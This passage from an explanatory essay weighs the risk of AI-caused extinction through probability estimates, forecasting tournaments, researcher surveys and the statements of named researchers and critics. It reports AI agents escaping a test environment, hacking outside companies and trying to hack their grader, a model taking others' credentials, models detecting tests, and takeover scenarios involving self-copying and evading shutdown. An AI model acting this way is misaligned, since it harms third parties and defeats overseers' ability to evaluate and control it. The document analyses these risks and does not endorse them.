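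This is a strong argument against sudden extinction, but a weaker one against a loss of control. An AI that needs people has a reason to keep them alive, but not to leave them in charge, just as people take good care of wheat because they need it and still decide where it grows.

Swoboda and colleagues separate the checkpoints before superintelligence from those after it, and think the later ones would be of little use. A superintelligence could earn money on financial markets and hack into weapons systems instead of waiting for someone to grant it access. If people tried to shut it down, they might find copies of it in many places, or find that power grids no longer worked without it.

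The best checkpoint is therefore the decision whether to build such a system. Stopping there would require people to recognise the danger beforehand and agree not to build it. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that either would happen, because new abilities often surprise developers and because companies compete. When an open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause in AI development, no leading company joined.

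Their case against the later checkpoints largely follows from the definition of superintelligence, which covers planning and persuasion as well as science. A doubter can agree that such a system would get past any safeguard and still think people would see weaker systems try and fail first. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how fast AI improves. The checkpoints are valuable if ability rises slowly, but if an intelligence explosion takes AI from human level to superintelligence within a year, people might pass several checkpoints before agreeing on what to do at the first.

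Their evidence about cooperation is also more mixed now. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) mentions that Anthropic voluntarily withheld its Mythos model, and that the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models in June 2026. The median expert on the institute's panel gives a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. So companies and governments do sometimes intervene, although a restriction in one country is far less than a worldwide agreement.

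The checkpoints argument gives little reason to doubt the other two routes. People who gradually lose influence pass each checkpoint willingly, because a cheaper way to run a hospital or a tax office does not look like a threat. With misuse, the person who is supposed to intervene may be the one planning the attack.

Swoboda and colleagues also examine what they call the argument from human frailty, according to which AI can threaten humanity only in combination with human failings, such as carelessness, selfishness or misplaced trust in machines. Since people already have good reasons to correct these failings, the argument goes, they have little need to spend money studying how a superintelligence might take over.

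The difficulty is deciding what counts as a failing. If every human decision that contributes to a disaster counts, the first premise is true of all technology and doesn't help anyone decide what to do. The premise may be false if only obvious mistakes count, because separate researchers could each act sensibly and still produce a dangerous combination of results. Swoboda and colleagues seem right to add that people may have to study takeover scenarios to find out which failings matter most. The argument is also about where to spend effort, and it gives no reason to think a catastrophe is improbable. If anything, it suggests that one is probable, since people have long been careless and selfish.

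Richards and colleagues compare the fear of extinction by AI to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad, however unlikely it is. They say an infinitely bad outcome can make any danger seem urgent, even if its probability is tiny. The comparison works for a probability of one in a billion but not for one in twenty, which is roughly what Carlsmith calculated.

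### Carlsmith's calculation

In 2021, Carlsmith gave a probability for each of his six premises, assuming the earlier ones were true. All six concern the period up to 2070.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Powerful planning systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 20.8% |
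| Some unsafe systems seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The third and fifth premises account for most of the doubt. On the third, Carlsmith thought ordinary testing would reveal many problems, and training against any visible attempt to gain power might help a lot. On the fifth, he noted that a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He thought the world might well react in time, though things would look dire by then.

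The result is very sensitive to these judgements. With both premises at 80% it would be about 21%, and with both at 10% it would be about 0.3%. Carlsmith's low and high estimates gave results from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but did not publish new figures for the premises with it. Someone who thinks progress since then has shown the first two premises to be true would get about 10% by multiplying his original figures for the other four.

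### How a chain of steps can mislead

Multiplying probabilities is correct only if each one takes the earlier steps into account, which is hard to do. Suppose that each of three steps has a 50% chance, so that simple multiplication gives 12.5%. But suppose that all three depend on whether AI is hard to control, which is itself a fifty-fifty question. If it is hard, each step has an 80% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 20% chance. The chance of all three is then

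(0.8³ + 0.2³) / 2 = 26%

which is more than twice as high. Each step that happens is evidence that AI is hard to control, so the correct figures to multiply are 50%, 68% and 76%. Someone who does not imagine the earlier steps vividly enough will write 50% each time and get an answer that is too low.

Splitting an argument into more steps also tends to lower the final probability, because people rarely feel certain enough to give a step 99%. Ten steps at 90% each multiply to only 35%. Carlsmith tried to check for this effect by rewriting his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admitted that the check was weak because he was already used to his original numbers.

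Carlsmith's figure also covers only one route to catastrophe, leaving out misuse and any gradual loss of influence in which AI does not seek power. If each of these three routes had an independent 5% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 14%.

Other mistakes make the answer too high. An argument with very few premises can hide doubtful steps, such as the step from beating people at chess or programming to beating their governments. One step can also make the next less likely. For example, a trillion-dollar disaster would give governments a powerful reason to restrict AI, but it would also be evidence that AI is hard to control, so the overall effect could go either way. Carlsmith had two more general doubts. Very specific visions of the future usually turn out to be wrong, and most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

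### What panels and tournaments forecast

People in the AI industry call their estimate of the probability of such a catastrophe "p(doom)". Axios cautions in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that there is no scientific way to determine it. Researchers can, however, ask many people the same precise question. The 2022 tournament and the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel both asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills over a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The tournament also asked whether AI would cause extinction, which it defined as a human population below 5,000. The figures below are all medians.

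| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Over 10% of people die** | | | |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| 2022 tournament, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| 2026 panel, experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| 2026 panel, experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| **Extinction** | | | |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
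| 2022 tournament, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The 2026 figures come from the ninth survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which ran from 19 May to 10 June. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant by 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The experts' 10% estimate of the chance of a catastrophe applies only if AI advances that fast. Someone who considered the two scenarios equally likely, and ignored those in between, would get an overall chance of 6%.

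In the rapid scenario, the median expert gives a 15% chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause by 2100, and attributes about two thirds of the risk to AI, compared with roughly 30% of the risk in the slow scenario. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that rapid progress is dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

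The panel thinks smaller disasters are likely. The median expert gives a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gives 70%. They most often expect the cause to be cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure. If progress is rapid, the median expert also gives a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. That outcome is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear, though it would not be an existential catastrophe.

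MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, reports much higher probabilities. The experts judged that, if current trends continue, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The panel's figures for 2030 are at least ten times lower, even in the rapid scenario. But "catastrophic" presumably covers much smaller disasters in the MIT survey, so its results are weak evidence for or against the fourth claim.

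### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, disease and other dangers, and they were rewarded for persuading one another. Because a correct prediction of extinction can't be rewarded afterwards, the institute also paid participants, on questions about the distant future, for correctly guessing what the others would forecast. Those who guessed best gave lower estimates of the danger. This may mean that they had better judgement, or only that superforecasters know one another well.

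Superforecasters gave low estimates even when they assumed that AGI would arrive. In a later survey, the organisers asked some of the participants to suppose that it would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Most of the disagreement is therefore about what AI would do rather than whether people will build it.

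There are good reasons to doubt the exact figures. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* cited a related survey of the public, in which people's estimates of the risk of extinction were about a million times lower when they were asked for odds, such as one in a million, instead of percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, but nobody had tested that. The experts were also not a random sample. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI.

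This may help explain why the tournament's AI experts gave 12% in 2022, while the panel's experts, assuming rapid progress, gave only 10% in 2026. AI advanced enormously in between, which if anything should have raised the estimates. The choice of experts probably affects these results at least as much as the evidence does.

After four months of discussion, neither side had moved the other much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions about the distant future, where nobody could soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were. An account by the superforecaster Peter McCluskey, described in Astral Codex Ten's *The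 Extinction Tournament*, suggests another explanation. He saw nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, thought 59 questions were too many for a serious argument about any of them, and said many superforecasters assumed that recent progress was hype.

### What kept the two camps apart

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group and a single main question. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues chose 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, most of them superforecasters. The participants spent eight weeks reading, arguing and forecasting. The main question was how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that for at least a million years kept either the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million.

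The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate explains little of the worried group's small shift, since three of the six who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to the danger. The figures show how far apart informed people can remain after debate, but not how opinion divides among experts, because the organisers chose the 22 participants for their disagreement.

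Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main cause of their disagreement. They also largely agreed that AI would become powerful. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed people in more than 95% of economically important fields, and the worried group gave 88%.

The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics also thought that AI would develop dangerous goals less often, that killing everyone would remain difficult, and that society would respond better. The two groups' forecasts were much closer when they covered a thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes. The worried group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people miserable in that period, and the sceptics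 gave 30%.

The organisers had hoped to find questions whose eventual answers would bring the groups together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. Sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their minds more than theory. The break-ins by Claude models in 2026 were partly that kind of demonstration, since a model took other people's credentials to finish its task. However, no model tried to avoid being shut down.

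These disagreements reflected different starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived, and expected humans to fare badly once AI was much more capable than people. That comparison has a weakness, because people can largely control how they build AI. Carlsmith makes this point about a similar comparison, noting that chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans.

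The sceptics still took the danger seriously. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one of them wrote. Another thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die as to a 25% chance, because both were far too high.

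## What leading researchers and developers have said, and how much their word counts

Most people have heard the warning about AI from well-known individuals rather than from forecasting panels. US Senator Bernie Sanders told the BBC in September 2026 that one would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts themselves are worried. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) objects that hardly anyone asks how the experts know.

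### From Turing to Hinton

Turing warned in a 1951 lecture, when only a handful of computers existed, that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". In a 1960 article in *Science*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener pointed to a draughts program that had learned to beat its programmer, Arthur Samuel. Wiener thought that a machine might act too fast for people to step in, so they should be sure that the purpose they gave it was the one they really wanted. Samuel replied in the same journal that a machine is not a genie and has no will of its own. This argument about misalignment took place five years before Good described an intelligence explosion.

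Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, has developed Wiener's point. He argues that if a machine maximises an objective that covers only some of the things people care about, it will often push the others to extremes, because the objective places no limits on them.

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award. Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely. He had thought general AI was decades away but no longer did. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Hinton puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Bengio, who paid the danger little attention for most of his career, now chairs the *International AI Safety Report*. LeCun thinks Hinton and Bengio are wrong about the danger.

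### Heads of AI companies

Sam Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", which the blog post *AI xrisk* quotes. He was then running a firm that invested in start-ups, and he helped found OpenAI ten months later.

Altman has since become a leading advocate of fast progress. But in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its training. He later said the industry might have to slow down so that society could prepare.

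Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google, in 2010, so almost all of his public record comes from his time as a company head. In 2023 he said the risks of AI deserved to be taken as seriously as climate change. He also forecasts that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade. Ball thinks this forecast dumbfounds people who develop drugs.

Dario Amodei was a researcher at Google in 2016 when he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper about accidents such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase that is in its way. He co-founded Anthropic in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and because he was alarmed by the OpenAI incident, in which agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was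 grading them. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Altman and Amodei both worried about AI before they ran AI companies, so commercial interest did not create the worry. That interest may have influenced their response, since each decided to build the technology himself.

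### Three joint statements

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compares the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed it. Their signatures are evidence that they take the danger seriously, but not that they think it is likely, since someone who put the risk at 1% could have signed sincerely.

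The superintelligence statement of October 2025, organised by the Future of Life Institute, went much further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed this one too, as did Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not.

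In July 2026, employees of those companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which now has 1,386 signatures. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, in case the world needs them. The statement does not call for a slowdown now or mention extinction. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, added that AI companies are very close to building AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Shengjia Zhao, another signatory, warned that a badly designed scheme could make things worse.

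### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate

On 8 September 2026, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had worked on pre-training for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, though he did not call it fake. In his account, researchers see the danger clearly but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also argued that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems.

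Coxon also wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior people who sound measured in the press admit their fear in private (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Others at Anthropic could have contradicted him, but Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. Hubinger personally put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem. Samuel Marks, who also leads safety research there, agreed that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction, and another safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

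Hubinger was giving a personal estimate of the risk from future systems. According to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*, he described the risk from existing models as low. His figure is still high compared with other forecasts. Even assuming rapid progress, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave less than half that chance to a smaller disaster over a longer period. Hinton told the BBC that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable".

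In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had been at Anthropic for only four months and had left two months before any of his shares would have vested. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he worried that competition would later lead it to do so, for example by skipping steps in oversight. He also thought fear of OpenAI and of China was sometimes excessive and helped people justify pressing ahead.

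Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a very similar complaint, his post had 6.1 million. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 had about one million. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, because the public had turned against data centres in the meantime. He also describes an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible simply because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against his claim.

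By November, some insiders' forecasts had become even more urgent. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the method of training language models on human preferences, now sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause. Few forecasts of catastrophe have such an early date. But he describes only a possibility, so a year without a takeover would be evidence against his view but wouldn't refute it.

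### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, he said that no incident had prompted the decision. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research on making models more capable. Amodei would like governments to impose a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

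Amodei calls a six-week delay in starting a training run "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which is probably a slight underestimate. The effect is small because only the training run is delayed. Anthropic's researchers can spend the six weeks looking for better methods to use when it begins.

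The 14-day wait causes a longer delay in the same model because it applies every time. If Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid self-improvement, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. All these numbers come from a very uncertain forecasting model.

Lifland and Amodei disagree more about what should happen next. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States seeks an agreement with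 China.

### Governments and politicians

In November 2023, 28 countries, including Britain, China and the United States, signed the Bletchley Declaration, agreeing that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. The idea of AI takeover also appears outside Silicon Valley. In 2024 a Chinese standards committee published a safety framework that lists, among future risks, AI that acquires resources, copies itself and tries to seize control from humans.

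Politicians responded to Coxon's resignation within about two days. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. In the same month, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development.

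The White House chose a gentler approach. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and letting the companies police themselves. Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*), although the two countries have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

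Politicians' warnings about extinction from AI matter for what governments will do, but they add little evidence about the danger. Most of these politicians heard about the risk from the same researchers, so treating their warnings as independent evidence would count the researchers' views twice.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys reach people who do not sign statements or post about resignations. The research group AI Impacts has run three large surveys of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It received 352 responses in 2016, 738 in 2022 (about 17% of those invited) and 2,778 in 2023 (about 15%).

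The median researcher in the 2016 survey gave a 5% chance that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, with human extinction as the survey's example. The later surveys added questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and different respondents received different versions.

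| Year | What would cause this outcome | Replies to the question | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | Future AI advances | 149 | 5% |
| 2022 | Human inability to control advanced AI | 162 | 10% |
| 2023 | Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% |
| 2023 | Human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% |
| 2023 | Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% |

These answers are inconsistent. Failing to control an AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the narrower question should not have a higher probability, yet its median was twice as high in both years. Mentioning loss of control probably made the danger easier to imagine. The surveys are good evidence that many researchers see a real chance of disaster, but they can't reliably show whether that chance is 5% or 10%.

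About 68% of the 2023 respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. The mean answer to the general question was 16%, far above the median, because a minority gave very high figures.

All three surveys, the last from autumn 2023, predate AI agents that can do a day's work or prove famous conjectures. The median had stayed at 5% since 2016 despite enormous progress, which may mean that researchers had expected the progress, or that few of them calculate this number with much care.

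### The dissenters

LeCun told the BBC in 2023 that the idea of AI taking over the world was "preposterously ridiculous". Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, said in 2015 that fearing killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Both understand neural networks as well as almost anyone who signed the statements.

Other dissenters accept that AI is dangerous but think talk of extinction draws attention to the wrong dangers. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, argues that such talk can obscure existing harms, even unintentionally. Among these harms, Ball lists fraud, child abuse images, copyright infringement and fake videos in elections. Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society at King's College London, thinks Coxon's and Hubinger's posts spread because they appealed to very old fears.

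The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell attributes the OpenAI break-in that alarmed Amodei to bad security. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. People could have switched the model off at any time if they had been paying attention. This is a fair account of the break-in, but it is less reassuring about later systems, since companies will probably keep making such mistakes while the agents become more capable.

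In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied such disagreements by using several language models to break down interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast into conclusions and the premises behind them. The models labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal belief, a definition or a value judgement, and two people checked the results for 30 speakers. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Because one guest can supply several conclusions, these figures don't show how many experts held each view.

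Koçak and colleagues then compared each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one, leaving out pairs from the same speaker. On existential risk, the two conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the 9,182 pairs. The share was only 37% on jobs and 26% on human relationships, because optimists and pessimists were often talking about different things. The disagreements over existential risk came mostly from differing beliefs about causes and differing forecasts, and seldom from differences over current facts or values.

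LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects people to have AI assistants that block manipulative AI much as a filter blocks spam. He also expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require extremely complex software to run for a century without a single fault.

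Both arguments have gaps. LeCun's works only if the defending assistants are aligned and at least as capable as the attackers. Yampolskiy's, if sound, shows that nobody can guarantee AI will stay safe forever, but nobody can guarantee that for nuclear weapons either, and the risk could be small even without a guarantee.

The study covers one podcast, whose host chose the guests, and people may not give their real reasons in an interview. But its findings match those of the Forecasting Research Institute's long debates between worried and sceptical forecasters, who also agreed on most facts and values.

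### What AI developers are experts in

Developers know things that outsiders don't, because they use models nobody else can try and see the results of failed experiments. Coxon said that models now detect when people are testing them, and that people who work with the models see this every day. On a question like that, a few months inside Anthropic may be worth more than decades of studying technology from outside.

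That knowledge bears most directly on what AI can do now, where Koçak and colleagues found the least disagreement. It also helps in forecasting AI's abilities over the next year or two. It helps much less in judging whether governments would react in time, whether an AI could build factories without anyone noticing, or how hard it would be to kill everyone. Hubinger's 10% depends on all of these. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause extinction, he pointed to the OpenAI break-in, which was already public.

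An expert on AI can easily misjudge its effects on the world, as Hinton did in 2016. He said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because within five years AI would read scans better than they did. AI did become good at reading many scans, but radiologists also do other work, and hospitals still need them.

This limit applies to dissenters as well, since no single profession covers the whole argument. LeCun is no more an expert on how governments respond to disasters than Hinton is. A scholar of science policy may know that subject well but have little basis for predicting what AI will be able to do in 2030.

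### Who goes into the field

People who fear AI are more likely to take jobs making it safe. Suppose a fifth of AI researchers put the risk of extinction above 10%, and they are eight times as likely as the others to go into alignment research. Two thirds of alignment researchers would then hold that view, even though four fifths of AI researchers did not. The worried alignment researchers would also spend every day with colleagues who shared their view.

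Anthropic probably attracts such people more than most companies do. Amodei writes that many of its recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice. Marks and Benton's support for Hubinger is therefore good evidence of what Anthropic's safety researchers believe, but much weaker evidence that they are right. Selection also keeps some people out. Someone who thinks the danger is overwhelming may refuse to work for an AI company, and someone who thinks AI is overrated has little reason to make a career of it.

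The conference surveys have less of this problem because most of their respondents do not work on safety. Their median of 5% to 10% is old, but it is a better guide to opinion in the field than the views of Anthropic's staff.

### The charge of hype

Many critics suspect that the warnings are advertising, because a product that could destroy humanity must be very powerful, and investors like powerful products. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible blunder or deliberate fear marketing. Other critics suspect that large companies want regulations that small competitors could not afford to follow.

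Amodei had commercial interests at stake when he called for a slowdown in September. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but he concludes that society should not leave the pace of AI development to Amodei or any other company head.

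But hype is a poor general explanation of the warnings. Turing and Wiener had nothing to sell, and Bengio and Russell are professors. O'Callahan (2026), who signed the July statement, replies in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that everyone he knows who signed it is sincere. He suspects that critics look for hidden motives partly because the alternative is frightening. He can speak only for the people he knows, but it would be odd if more than a thousand employees had all signed as a sales tactic.

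Dissenters also have interests. LeCun worked until 2025 for Meta, which had good commercial reasons to oppose strict rules on AI, and he has since founded a company to develop his alternative to language models. Anyone who dismisses a view because its holder has an interest in it would have to dismiss his too.

Ball makes the charge more carefully in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He accepts that Coxon and Hubinger were acting in good faith, but thinks Hubinger's number seems "plucked out of thin air". He argues that the industry has spent years presenting its leaders as geniuses whose creations ordinary people cannot understand, and that the leaders now seem to believe it. On this view, a researcher can sincerely exaggerate the danger because doing so makes the work seem momentous.

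This is psychologically plausible, and it is a good reason to ask Hubinger how he reached his number, but it doesn't show whether that number is too high. Someone who overrates their own importance could still be right about the danger, and the same argument would apply equally well to the physicists who built the atomic bomb.

### Resignations and delays as evidence

People reasonably take a warning more seriously when the person giving it has given something up. Coxon's resignation is hard to see as marketing. He gave up his Anthropic shares and, if he keeps his word, a career in one of the best-paid industries in the world. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still owns shares in OpenAI, so he could profit if warnings like his really did raise the value of AI companies. But he accused OpenAI of recklessness too, and the restrictions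 he hopes for would probably hurt it.

Hubinger stayed in his job, which some people would take as a sign that he does not believe his own estimate. He could answer that if careful researchers leave, less careful ones will take over. But someone who wanted to keep a high salary could give the same answer, so his staying is weak evidence either way.

Anthropic's delay is somewhere in between. Six weeks without starting a training run could lose the company part of its lead, and if the purpose was to sell shares at a high price, the announcement came almost two weeks too late. The company is also making other sacrifices, including moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, according to a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). But a reputation for caution helps Anthropic recruit, and outsiders cannot check what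 it would have done in those weeks without the delay. The AI Futures Project's estimate roughly implies that a delay can set the company back and still do almost nothing for everyone else.

Even complete sincerity doesn't show that a belief is true. The chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes, was so convinced of the benefits of vitamin C that he took huge doses of it for decades. He expected it to help cancer patients, but controlled trials at the Mayo Clinic found that it did not. Engineers at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets were just as sincere in January 1986, when they argued against launching *Challenger* in freezing weather. They were right, and they could point to rubber seals damaged in an earlier cold launch, which anyone could have examined without knowing or trusting them. Hubinger's estimate would be worth much more if he published his reasoning,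 because other people could then check which steps depend on what he has seen at Anthropic.

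## The objection that it sounds like science fiction

Many people are unmoved by warnings from Hinton or Hubinger because the idea sounds like the plot of a film. In 2023 the White House press secretary laughed when a reporter asked whether it was crazy to worry that AI would kill everyone. People who call the warning science fiction may mean any of four things, and each can be written as an argument with two premises.

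| Meaning | Premises | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It has no scientific support | People should believe a prediction only if scientific evidence supports it. No such evidence supports this one. | People should not believe it |
| It comes from films and novels | People believe the warning because of fiction. Fiction is not evidence. | The belief has no good basis |
| It is too strange to be true | The scenario is unlike anything that has happened. Predictions like that are almost always false. | The warning is almost certainly false |
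| It diverts attention from present harms | Talk of extinction takes attention and money away from the harm AI does now. That harm deserves them more. | People should talk less about extinction |

Only the argument from strangeness is meant to show that the warning is false. Even if any of the others succeeded, AI could still be as dangerous as believers think.

### Whether any science supports it

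The complaint that the danger lacks scientific support was fair when Turing and Good were writing. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on the danger, describes the early ideas as pure speculation, without a formal framework or observations to support them. Researchers began formal work only in the 2000s.

Some critics think the subject is still mostly speculation. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price quotes a Washington Post article that called extinction by AI "a purely hypothetical risk". In the AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023), the institute's managing director, Sarah Myers West, calls much of the talk "more rhetoric than grounded analysis". In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), Grba objects that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* treats a superintelligent machine as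 obviously possible and never explains how it would come about. Like LeCun, Grba doubts that a machine would make domination its purpose.

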